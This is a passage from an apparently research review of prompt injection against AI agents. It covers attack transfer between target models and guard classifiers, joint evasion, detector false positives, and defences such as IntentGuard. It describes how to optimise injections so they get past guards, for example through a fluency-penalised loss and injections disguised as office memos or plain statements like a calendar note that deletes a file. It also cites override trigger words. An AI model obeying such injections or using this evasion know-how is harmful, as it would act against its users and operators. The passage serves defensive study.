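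These rates are also higher than an attacker should expect in practice. In InjecAgent, the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. On AgentDojo, where the agent has many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But these agents completed only 63% and 40% of the attacker's tasks, respectively, even when the user openly asked for them.

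Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. An attacker model trained against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, succeeded 36% of the time on Luna and 76% on Llama 3.3 70B, which it had not been trained against. Attacker models trained against GPT-OSS-20B and its defended versions succeeded 1% to 6% of the time on Luna. The Luna injections never worked on the version of Llama defended with SecAlign, but injections trained directly against that version worked 82% of the time.

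### From guard to guard and from target to guard

There is little evidence that attacks transfer from one guard to another. Hackett and colleagues were slightly more successful against Azure Prompt Shield when they used word rankings from an open detector. RL-Hammer's training against the GPT-4o-mini judge also eliminated the remaining detections by Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector, neither of which was used in the training. This suggests transfer from a large judge to small classifiers, but those classifiers had initially flagged fewer than 20% of the injections.

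Researchers have hardly measured target-to-guard transfer. Most of the evidence is in the detector table above, where the rows for GCG and for RL-Hammer without the judge give eight detection rates for text made only to hijack a target. Six of these rates are higher than for the plain request, one is the same and one is lower, so optimizing against the target usually made the text easier to detect. Derya and Sunar saw the same with JBShield, which caught nearly all the strings they had optimized against the target alone.

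Joint success can rise even when the guard catches more attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked the target in every test case, so its joint success rate equals the share of attacks that each detector missed, which was 84% for Prompt Guard 2, 83% for Protect AI's detector and 15% for the judge. The plain request always passed Prompt Guard 2 but hijacked the target only 31% of the time. The rise from 31% to 84% came entirely from hijacking the target more often, and it would have been slightly larger if Prompt Guard 2 had not caught 16% of RL-Hammer's attacks.

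The comparison covers four detectors, gives no false positive rates and uses injections from one benchmark. The newer transfer results from Shilov and colleagues include defended targets, but none with a separate guard. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attacked a guarded system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, and succeeded on 13% of attempts, compared with 6% for the best template. But their search could query the whole system, so this was a direct attack rather than a transfer attack.

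### Fluency as a term in the loss

An attacker who wants an optimized string to pass a perplexity filter can treat the filter as one more guard. The combined loss then gains a third term,

$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{guard}} + \mu\,\log \text{PPL}(x),$$

where $\mu$ sets how much improbable wording counts against a candidate. The search now rejects many swaps that would have helped against the target, because they make the sentence ungrammatical. A large $\mu$ produces readable text that may do nothing, and a small one leaves the string visible.

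Pan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much less effective readable attacks can be. Against a SecAlign model, GCG strings worked on 16% to 59% of new examples, depending on the dataset. AutoDAN and PAIR, two jailbreak methods that produce readable prompts, worked on 1% at most. Both had often done well on the examples used to develop the attacks, reaching 80% and 93% on one dataset, but they failed to generalize to new ones. Fluency can't fully explain this failure, because PEZ and GBDA, two methods that produce nonsense, also worked on no more than 6% of new examples.

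Attacks trained with reinforcement learning seem able to stay fluent with little loss of success. RL-Hammer's attacker model starts out writing natural sentences and mostly continues to, even without a fluency term. Wen and colleagues also tried a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior, and even a small one noticeably lowered success. That penalty restricts what the model proposes as well as how it phrases it, so the drop can't be attributed to fluency alone. Adding the judge's verdict to the reward, a stricter demand than passing a perplexity filter, lowered the hijack rate only from 100% to 97%.

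## Why the same input fools both models

Text that an attacker optimizes only against the target usually becomes easier for a guard to detect, yet attackers still find inputs that fool both. The guard and the target may share errors because they descend from the same model, were trained on the same data, or learned to recognize instructions in the same way. Or their errors may be unrelated, and the attacker tries so many inputs that a few happen to fool both.

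The explanations call for different remedies. An operator can replace a guard that is too closely related to the target, but a new guard does little against an attacker who keeps searching. The explanations also lead to different predictions about lift, which is above 1 when the two failures coincide more often than they would by chance. Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks, and several of the most careful experiments involved no guard.

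### A shared base model

Developers usually make a guardrail classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained base model. If the language model behind it started from the same base model, both may have inherited a tendency to misinterpret the same inputs.

| Guard | Base model | Targets with the same base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B and models fine-tuned from it |
| Llama Guard 4 | A cut-down Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Scout |
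| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 of the same size |
| Protect AI's detector, PIGuard | DeBERTa-v3 | None in common use |
| Prompt Guard (86M, both versions) | mDeBERTa | None in common use |
| The target under another prompt | The target | The target |

One input can fool a guardrail and the model behind it even when the two don't share a base model. Nasr and colleagues hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Protect AI's detector, which is built on DeBERTa, a model that labels text rather than writing it. Huang and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4 behind Llama Guard 3, which is built on Meta's Llama.

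When two models share a base, they tend to fail on the same prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 small models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in their random seed. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each model answered each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts instead of refusing, and correlated these rates between models.

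| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Models that shared only their design and safety training failed on largely the same prompts. This overlap increased far more when models also shared a pretraining run than when they shared only pretraining data. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

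A shared family name is weak evidence that two models are closely related. Meta pretrained the 8B and 70B Llama models separately, so Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.3 70B come from different pretrained models. Guards also don't group neatly by family. *LongGuard* (2026), which groups 15 guards by how they fail on long inputs, puts Llama Guard 4 with a version of Qwen3Guard, and ShieldGemma with WildGuard.

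Chang and colleagues' models had at most a billion parameters, and none was a guardrail classifier. Fine-tuning a model to output a label may change it more than teaching it to refuse does.

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) optimized jailbreaks on several released models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked best on fine-tuned versions of the model they were optimized on. All of these were chat models, but Tan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern in text classifiers. Prompt Guard's failure on spaced-out letters also seems to come from its base model.

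A guard built from a chat model may also keep that model's tendency to answer prompts instead of classifying them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards and reported that adversarial inputs could make some of them stop acting as classifiers.

### Prompts made on Llama that passed other companies' guards

If ancestry were the main cause, an attack made on one model should get past guards related to that model more often than it gets past unrelated ones. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reports results that bear on this prediction, although it was studying something else. The attack targeted systems that use test-time scaling, where a model writes several candidate answers and the system picks the best. It repeatedly altered a harmful request, without using output from any guard,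 and kept the versions that made the candidates more alike and more compliant.

Finished prompts made on Llama 3.1 8B, with eight candidate answers, passed Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's two moderation services about 82% of the time on average. OpenAI's older service, Text Moderation, missed the most. If shared ancestry explained the misses, Llama Guard 3 should have missed the most, because it descends from Llama 3.1 8B.

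One possible reason is that the older service covers categories such as hate, sexual content and violence, while many of the test requests concerned hacking, fraud or misinformation. Prompts made on Llama were also the most effective overall, against the guards and against commercial chat models from other companies. A shared base model would give them an advantage only against models related to Llama.

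The 82% measures only evasion. Nahin and colleagues give no evasion rate for the unaltered requests, so the optimization may have contributed little to that figure. In the same setting, Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful output for 46.5% of the requests. If the 82% covers all the prompts, the share that beat both a typical guard and the target is between 28.5% and 46.5%, and the lift is between 0.75 and 1.22. Because that range includes 1, the two failures may not have been positively correlated.

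The task in the prompt can matter more than shared weights, so a guard with the target's exact weights doesn't always fail on the same inputs. When Chen and colleagues had models both classify web pages and act on them, the models had flagged 74% of the injections they followed. StruQ and SecAlign, used as their own guards, missed nearly every optimized input when classifying but followed only about 5% of those inputs as targets.

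To isolate the effect of ancestry, someone could fine-tune two guards on identical data, one starting from the target's base model and the other from a separately pretrained model. If ancestry matters, the first guard should have the higher lift.

### Shared training data

Developers often train guards and target models on the same public datasets. For example, WildGuardMix was built to train the guard WildGuard, and Chang and colleagues also used it in their models' safety training. If a dataset lacks a style of attack, both models may be unprepared for it. Synthetic data can leave the same gap, because many developers generate it with the same few large models.

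If this explanation is right, joint failures should cluster in styles of attack that are missing from the shared data, regardless of which base models are used. Adding examples of one of these styles to only one model's training data should help only that model, which would still reduce joint failures.

The best evidence that training data can make unrelated models fail alike comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They studied 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and measured how similarly each pair represents ordinary text:

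1. Each model processes 10,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers record its activations at a layer about four fifths of the way through.
2. For each prompt, they list the 100 other prompts with the closest activations.
3. The similarity of two models is the number of entries their lists share, divided by the number of different entries in the two lists together.

If two models share 59 of the 100 neighbours on each list, for example, the similarity is 59/141, or 0.42.

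They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. No highly similar pair of models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so jailbreaks can also transfer for reasons other than similarity.

In a second experiment, the researchers made models more similar by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. The imitator trained on the other model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. To preserve its safeguards, it also trained on its own refusals of harmful requests, but it never saw the other model's answers to such requests. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In this pair and two others, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked more often on the model it had imitated. Distillation may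 have changed which jailbreaks counted as strong, which could explain part of this increase in success.

The models in each pair came from different companies, so a shared base model can't explain the change. A guard trained on text written by the target, or by a model whose output also trained the target, might become similar to the target in the same way. But guards are usually trained on labels, which carry much less information than full answers, and Angell and colleagues did not test any guards.

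*AnchorRep* (2026) defends a model by training its activations to differ from those of a second model, called the anchor. Anchors from a different model family worked better than anchors from the same family, though one might expect the opposite if inherited weaknesses were the main problem.

Shared defensive training may have a similar effect. In Wen and colleagues' tests, injections trained against the 8B version of SecAlign succeeded 99% of the time on the 70B version, which has a different base model but was trained to resist injections by the same method. But injections trained against GPT-4o also succeeded on the 70B version 70% of the time, so it was fairly vulnerable anyway. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT models have similar patterns of vulnerability, with correlations around 0.9. Models from one company probably share both data and methods,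 so the correlations don't show which is responsible.

Chang and colleagues' results suggest that data plays a smaller role, since training on a different pretraining collection lowered the correlation only from 0.811 to 0.779. That result covers only pretraining data, though, and developers usually add examples of attacks during fine-tuning. The researchers also replaced the safety data in one experiment, and the benefit of sharing a pretraining run stayed about the same. But the two models in each pair still had the same safety data, so the experiment doesn't show whether models with different safety data fail on different prompts.

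Testing whether shared training data makes both models fail on the same input would require two guards with the same base model, one trained on the data used to train the target model to resist attacks and the other on newly collected data with no overlap.

### A shared idea of what an instruction looks like

Most attacks in a guard's training data look like commands, so the guard learns to flag commands. A target trained to resist injections learns to ignore commands in retrieved text. A passage that states a fact or describes a procedure may not look like a command to either model. For example, if a company guide names a new account for invoice payments, the guard may classify this as ordinary office text, and the target may then use that account when its user asks it to pay a bill.

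Two results fit this explanation. The email in the EchoLeak attack was worded as an ordinary request to its human recipient. Prompt Guard 2 flagged all of Wen and colleagues' requests that contained a stock attack phrase but none of the plain ones, which still hijacked the target 31% of the time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared two kinds of jailbreak on the same guard, an 8-billion-parameter model in front of Vicuna-7B. One attack placed sentences from a fixed list of framing text before the harmful request. It succeeded 74% of the time without the guard and 3% with it. In the other attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the request itself. This attack succeeded 22% of the time without the guard and 19% with it, using about a thirtieth of the search budget. They explain that the guard detected the framing sentences as an attack but classified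 the rewritten requests as benign.

The guarded and unguarded searches used different prompts, so the small drop from 22% to 19% doesn't measure the lift. The attacks were also jailbreaks, in which a rewrite can disguise a harmful subject as well as a command.

Lift should depend on the target's training. A target that hasn't been trained to ignore commands tends to obey blunt ones, which the guard catches best, so lift should be below 1. In the email competition, it was about 0.35. A target trained to ignore commands resists the same attacks that the guard blocks but may still act on the statements that the guard lets through, so lift should be above 1.

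Guards from different companies may also resemble each other. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several ways of screening an agent's proposed actions on 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have overlapped on 1.1% of the actions, but they overlapped on 5.2%, almost five times as many. The errors of one of those judges and a set of 174 text patterns overlapped on 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they were independent.

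Pairing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage over pairing judges from the same company. This counts against a shared base model as the main cause. It is consistent with language models having similar ideas of what is dangerous, but it would also fit overlapping training data. Yang compared guards with each other, not with a target model, and no attacker adapted to the guards. The text patterns were independent but still unreliable, missing 53% of the dangerous actions on cloud and infrastructure tasks, which they weren't written for.

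Researchers could test this explanation on its own by writing each attack as a command, a polite request and a statement of fact, all with the same goal. They would then run every form on one guard and on two versions of a target model, one from before training against injections and one from after. If lift rose from below 1 to above 1 after the training, the likely cause would be that the guard and the target distinguish instructions from other text in a similar way.

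### Selection by the search

In the earlier invented example, where the two models fail independently, 20 of 1,000 injections pass the guard and hijack the target. The attacker will use only those 20, so every input they use fools both models even though the two failures are unconnected.

If this is all that happens, the lift among the original candidates should be 1. For random candidates, the average number of attempts per success is

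$$\frac{1}{P(\text{evasion})\times P(\text{hijack})\times \text{lift}},$$

which is 50 here. A success every 17 attempts or so would mean a lift of about 3. The formula doesn't apply to a search that learns as it goes, because its later candidates are better than its earlier ones.

Lift can also mislead if researchers calculate it after the attacker has selected the inputs. The table shows the same invented attack with different sets of inputs included.

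| Inputs counted | Total | Pass the guard | Hijack the target | Both | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| Only those that beat at least one model | 280 | 100 | 200 | 20 | 0.28 |
| All candidates plus 100 known joint successes | 1,100 | 200 | 300 | 120 | 2.2 |

A public dataset that mixes ordinary attempts with famous successes can therefore give a high lift even when there is no connection between the models, while leaving out complete failures can give a low lift.

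Every optimized attack involves some selection, but selection doesn't fully explain why the same prompt fools both models. Nahin and colleagues suggest that searching against Llama 3.1 8B yielded stronger prompts because it was harder to jailbreak than models such as Qwen3 8B, which complied with almost every request. But if the guard's errors were unrelated to the target's, prompts selected for beating a harder target would be no more likely to pass the guard. If the harder search did produce prompts that guards miss more often, something in those prompts must have helped against both models.

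Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how luck in the search can distort such comparisons. When they attacked two simple filters separately, both attacks succeeded on 65% of the harmful requests. A single search against both filters together succeeded on 72%. They attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards, but these two filters blocked only 0 and 7 of 800 adversarial prompts, so they had little chance to interact. A more likely reason is that a request counts towards the 65% only if two separate searches both happen to succeed.

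Researchers could isolate the effect of selection by saving every candidate, including the discarded ones, and calculating lift at each stage of the search. They could also replace the guard with a filter that passes a random 10% of texts and so has nothing in common with the target. If a real guard that passes the same share takes about as many queries to beat as the random filter, selection alone may explain the joint successes. The comparison would be rough because, unlike a random filter, a real guard treats near-copies alike.

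### Attacks that are easier against every model

Some attacks are better than others, and this alone can push lift above 1. Let $g_i$ be the chance that attack $i$ passes the guard and $h_i$ the chance that it hijacks the target. Even if the two outcomes are independent for each attack, the lift over the whole collection is

$$1+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,h)}{\bar g\,\bar h},$$

where the bars are averages and the covariance is positive if attacks that pass the guard more often also hijack the target more often. Suppose half the attacks have a 30% chance of passing and a 60% chance of hijacking, and the other half have 10% and 20%. On average, 20% pass, 40% hijack and 10% do both. Independence would predict 8%, so the lift is 1.25.

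Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much this matters for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests succeeded. Excluding the 8B guard, which blocked nearly everything in the main attack, the safeguards had an average correlation of 0.585 with one another. This fell by 71%, to 0.171, once they accounted for how easily each request succeeded with no safeguard. On Llama 2, which refuses more often, the drop was only 34%.

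Three runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard produced results that correlated at 0.620 on average. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. The 0.585 correlation could therefore mostly reflect which requests are easy to get answered, rather than a weakness the safeguards share.

For pairs of judges, Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts a miss. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the true share.

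Difficulty also isn't a complete explanation, because it doesn't explain what makes an attack easy. If plain statements get past both models because neither treats them as commands, those statements will count as easy attacks. Adjusting for difficulty would then remove the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

### A controlled test

A test that separates these explanations needs one target and four guards. Two guards would share the target's base model and two would not. Within each pair, one would learn from the data used in the target's safety training and the other from unrelated data. The test would then have these steps:

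1. Train several copies of each guard, so that the quirks of one training run don't decide the result.
2. Set every guard to the same false positive rate, and check that they all miss about the same share of attacks. Lift can't go far above 1 for a guard that misses nearly everything, so unequal miss rates would make the comparison unfair.
3. Collect one set of attacks without consulting any of these models. Include commands, requests and statements of fact with the same goals.
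4. Run the target on every attack several times, including the attacks that the guards block.
5. Report the lift for each guard, both overall and among attacks of similar difficulty, as measured on other models.
6. Run the same search against each guarded target with the same number of queries, and save all the candidates.

The table gives the lift that each explanation predicts on the attacks from step 3.

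| Explanation | Same base, same data | Same base, other data | Other base, same data | Other base, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | Above 1 | Above 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Shared training data | Above 1 | Near 1 | Above 1 | Near 1 |
| Shared idea of an instruction | Not 1 | Not 1 | Not 1 | Not 1 |
| Selection | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

More than one explanation may be true, so the result would probably be a mixture of what we would expect from each. If selection were the only explanation, the attacks from step 3 would fool both models only as often as we would expect from their separate failure rates, and the search in step 6 would find more attacks that fool both by trying many inputs.

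The test would need thousands of attacks. Suppose each guard misses 10% of all attacks and the target obeys 20% of them. With 1,000 attacks, each guard misses about 100. A lift of 1 means the target obeys 20 of those 100, and a lift of 1.5 means it obeys 30. The difference between two guards with those lifts is only about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 4,000 attacks, it would be about 3.3 standard errors.

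No published study appears to have run this test. Chang and colleagues carefully varied the pretraining run and the data, but only in target models. Nahin and colleagues tested real guards without matching them for accuracy, base model or data. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that testing whether a shared underlying network causes shared failures would require changing the network while keeping the defences fixed, which they did not do.

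Part of the test would take little compute. Chang and colleagues took their base models from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of its 25 datasets, and they have released their safety-trained versions. Someone could fine-tune guards from the same base models and compare related and unrelated pairs of guard and model. But models with a billion parameters may be too weak to carry out many injected tasks, so the results might not hold for the larger models that run real agents.

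## Whether a detector can define an injected instruction

The wording of a sentence often isn't enough to determine whether it is an injected instruction. The same sentence can be a legitimate request, a quotation or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user asked for. If guards and targets fail together because they recognize instructions by similar rough cues, a better definition might help at least one of them, but it would have to take this context into account.

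### One calendar note in three contexts

Nasr and colleagues print an injection that got past Protect AI's detector. It reads like an office memo. Under a new company policy, anyone who reschedules a calendar event must log the change by deleting a tracking file, and the note gives the file's number. Here are three invented situations in which an assistant might read it:

- **Request.** The company's IT department put the note in the office manual. A user asks the assistant to move a meeting and follow the manual, so deleting the file is part of the job.
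- **Quotation.** The security team quotes the note in an email warning staff about a recent attack. A user asks for a summary of the email, so the assistant should mention the note and delete nothing.
- **Attack.** An outsider puts the note in the description of a meeting invitation. A user asks the assistant to move the meeting, and the numbered file is one that the user needs.

A guard that receives only the note computes the same score in all three cases, because its inputs are identical. If it blocks the note, it raises two false alarms, and if it passes the note, it misses the attack. More training can't change this, so the guard needs information from outside the note.

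Even the quotation isn't entirely safe, because the target may still delete the file, although the author of the email meant no harm. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, give a real example of this kind of mistake without an attacker. They told a model to summarize an email about a team-building event and ignore any requests in it. The email asked its human reader to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

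### Four possible definitions

A detector's developers have to choose what to label as an injection, and each obvious choice goes wrong in both directions.

| An injection is... | Harmless text it would flag | Attack it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| any command in the data | a professor's email on how to submit homework | a statement that invoices now go to a new account |
| text that changes what the target does | a notice that a meeting has moved to another room | text that takes effect only when the user makes a certain request |
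| an instruction that departs from the user's task | a booking site's request to choose a seat before paying | the calendar note, which claims to be a step in rescheduling |
| an instruction from a source without authority | a client's to-do list that the user asked the assistant to work through | a request from a colleague's hacked account |

The easiest definition to train on is that an injected instruction is a command, because a guard can look for commands using the text alone. The other definitions require a test run of the target model, the user's request, or a record of who may give which orders.

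### Defining an instruction by its position

Zverev and colleagues avoid judging the wording. They treat the model as having two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and move the same sentence from one to the other. Write $u$ for the user's request, $d$ for the data and $p$ for the sentence they move, which they call a probe. The target's separation score is the average

$$\text{sep}(f) = \mathbb{E}\; D\big(f(u,\,p+d),\; f(u+p,\,d)\big),$$

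where $D$ measures how much the two distributions of outputs differ. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores 0, because it can't tell where the probe came from. A model that follows the probe only as an instruction gets a high score.

Nobody can compute this exactly, so the practical score uses probes, which are questions with a one-word answer. In one test, the model has to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the data also contains a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as text to analyse. The score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in the instructions.

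On 9,160 such items, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13% and 73%. A prompt explaining which part was data raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, but GPT-4 had helped to write the test. Even with that prompt, it answered hundreds of questions that it should have ignored. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they also answered fewer of the probes placed in the instructions. That share fell from 67.8% to 50.0% on average, and from 83% to 17% for Llama 2. *ASIDE* (2025) instead changes the model's architecture, rotating the numerical representation of every data token so that the model can distinguish data from instructions. It reports better separation scores without special safety training.

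This definition is easy to apply because the application already knows which text it fetched and which the user typed. However, the calendar note appears to be part of the user's task, unlike a question about crows. The score also treats following any instruction in the data as a failure, even if the instruction is on a to-do list that the user asked the assistant to complete.

### When the attacker wants the same task done

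DataSentinel missed most of the optimized inputs when the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis. Liu and colleagues regard this case as closer to a traditional adversarial example than to an injection. In an adversarial example, the model still performs the user's task but gets the wrong answer, as when a spam filter accepts a message that a spammer has reworded to get past it.

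The distinction matters little to the operator. They measured the target separately and found that it gave the attacker's answer on every one of these inputs, so the 87% that DataSentinel missed defeated both models. The distinction is also unclear. The one optimized input they print contains broken pieces of a command to ignore earlier instructions, though they don't state which user task it was made for. They suggest that a guard could also check whether the data makes sense and is grammatical, which might catch garbled text like this but not a fluent review written to mislead.

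They also acknowledge the opposite problem, that DataSentinel may flag a chatbot user's own instructions as an attack when the user pastes in a document along with instructions for handling it. They propose giving the guard more context, such as the chat history.

### How much harmless text detectors block

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench largely to measure this problem. They took 872 of its difficult harmless prompts from three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, choosing ones about topics such as security, system prompts or model behaviour. They wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks without asking for anything improper. A second person relabelled a sample of 200 without seeing the original labels and agreed on 199, so mislabelled attacks can't explain much of the result.

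The table shows how many of these prompts each detector blocked at a threshold of 0.5 or its default setting. Shire and Kim trained the first three detectors themselves. The F1 scores come from a separate test on ordinary prompts and attacks.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Public prompts blocked | Written prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 31% | 48% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 46% | 48% |
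| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.97 | 46% | 33% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.90 | 8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 83% | 77% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.57 | 24% | 10% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.54 | 10% | 22% |

The fine-tuned DeBERTa detector looks nearly perfect on the ordinary test, where it blocked only 1.2% of harmless prompts. But it also blocks many difficult harmless prompts, and moving its threshold doesn't solve this. In one training run, it scored 32% of these prompts at 0.9 or higher and 63% at 0.1 or lower, leaving few in between. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or more, even the one that blocked the fewest public prompts blocked 23% of them on average.

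Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data. The share of written prompts that the DeBERTa detector blocked fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the share of public prompts it blocked fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Using fewer of the added prompts made no clear difference. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the style of the new examples rather than the difference between discussing an attack and making one. Shire and Kim did not try training on prompts that resemble the public ones, which might work better.

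The blocked prompts suggest that the detectors respond to explicit instructions and to phrases associated with attacks. The DeBERTa detector blocked 59% of public prompts with an explicit instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 25% of the rest. The word-count model gave a score of 0.72 to a prompt that asked it to explain why a phrase telling a model to disregard its system prompt is risky. A hand-written list of suspicious patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts.

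Shire and Kim suspect that training specifically on injections causes the over-blocking, since their own detectors blocked more of the difficult prompts than the two general safety models did. Protect AI's detector doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was trained on injections but blocked the smallest share of the public prompts.

The public prompts also consist of messages people typed to a chatbot or instructions they wrote for one. A request to act as a travel agent is legitimate when it comes from the user, but would be suspicious in a hotel review. The benchmark therefore measures false alarms on users' own requests better than on the documents an agent retrieves. In the closest test to retrieved data, Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts in JSON, a format that tools often return. The DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of them, and 92% when the prompt began with a line resembling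 a system instruction. These prompts came from the difficult set, so the figures don't apply to ordinary tool output.

### Trigger words

*InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced the detector later renamed PIGuard, explains some false alarms more simply. Detectors learn to associate words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", with the label "malicious". The second version of Protect AI's detector and Meta's first Prompt Guard both flagged a harmless sentence because it contained "ignore". The paper includes NotInject, a test of harmless sentences that contain one, two or three such trigger words.

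*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran newer guards on NotInject. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on those with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%, while ShieldGemma flagged nothing. There seem to be only 113 sentences for each number of trigger words, so Llama Guard 4's increase amounts to three sentences. Most of these guards look for harmful content in general, so one that flags nothing here may also miss injections.

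Real documents may be harder for a detector to judge than short sentences with a trigger word added. *CAPTURE* (2025) places the same kinds of words in text from six subject areas and trains separate detectors for three of them (Python programming, films and stocks). A detector for one area can learn what ordinary requests in that area look like, but an email assistant handles every subject. PIGuard's developers had reduced its dependence on trigger words, but in tests by Nasr and colleagues it still disrupted much of an agent's ordinary work.

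### One real alarm in 112

False positives matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 document in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a guard catches 90% of injections and flags 1% of harmless documents. Out of a million documents:

- 100 contain an injection, and the guard flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the guard flags 9,999 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 1 in 112. In general, if a share $\pi$ of documents contain an attack, the share of alarms that are real is

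$$\frac{\pi\,r}{\pi\,r+(1-\pi)\,q},$$

where $r$ is the share of attacks that the guard catches and $q$ is its false positive rate. For half the alarms to be real here, $q$ would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in roughly 11,000 harmless documents. The ordinary test in PIDS-Bench contains about 1,850 harmless prompts, too few to establish such a low rate.

Shire and Kim did a similar calculation for their own detectors. With 999 harmless inputs for each attack, 7.0% of the DeBERTa detector's alarms and 3.8% of the DistilBERT detector's alarms would be real. These figures use the false positive rates on ordinary prompts, so the percentages would be lower in an application that handles many questions about security.

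An automatic block takes less work than an alarm that a person has to review, but the user still loses the document. Staff who find that 111 of every 112 blocked documents were harmless will probably raise the threshold or start approving everything. The guard's earlier mistakes then help an attacker whose text resembles ordinary office writing. The proportion of attacks also varies between users. For an executive whom attackers target every day, it may be far higher than 1 in 10,000, and the same guard would be more useful.

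### Guards that receive the user's task

A guard that receives the user's request along with the suspicious text can distinguish a homework reminder that the user wants summarized from one that the assistant is about to act on. MELON, described earlier, checks the target's proposed tool calls instead of the wording of the data.

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, define the problem by what the target plans to do. An instruction counts as an injection if it comes from an untrusted part of the prompt *and* the target intends to follow it. Their defence, IntentGuard, works on models that write out their reasoning before they answer:

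1. The application begins the model's reasoning with a sentence that leads it to list the instructions it means to follow.
2. When the model is about to finish reasoning, the application makes it revise the list. This is meant to catch text that changes the model's mind partway through.
3. A program compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the prompt and finds the stretches with the most similar words.
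4. If an instruction came from untrusted data, the application either asks the user to confirm it or hides that stretch and runs the model again.

This method handles the calendar note better than a text classifier can. In the quotation case, a target that is only going to summarize the email lists no deletion, so nothing happens. In the attack, the target would have to list the deletion, and the program would trace it to the invitation.

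Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on AgentDojo and on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites. The table gives attack success rates on AgentDojo with the open model Qwen3-32B. The PromptArmor defence uses a language model to look for injections in the data. The "prompt" row uses an instruction that tells the model which part of its input is data, similar to those Zverev and colleagues tried.

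| Defence | Fixed template | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 62% | 72% |
| Prompt | 45% | 54% | 69% |
| PromptArmor | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| IntentGuard | 4% | 4% | 9% |

The PAIR attacker took IntentGuard's reasoning steps into account, and the prompt that greatly helped GPT-4 with questions about crows did almost nothing to stop it. The two tests used different models, but the contrast suggests that a high separation score on unrelated questions doesn't predict resistance to deliberate attacks.

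Kang and colleagues report no false positives on either benchmark. But AgentDojo has only 97 ordinary tasks, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If 1 document in 10,000 contained an attack, a 3% rate would produce about 300 false alarms for every attack.

The zero is also surprising given IntentGuard's definition. MELON's false positives on the same benchmark all came from requests to act on outside text, such as a bill, and IntentGuard should flag such instructions too. It may not have done so because the target listed only the user's request to pay the bill, and not the details it took from the bill. If so, an attacker who changes the details rather than adding an instruction could also get past the guard.

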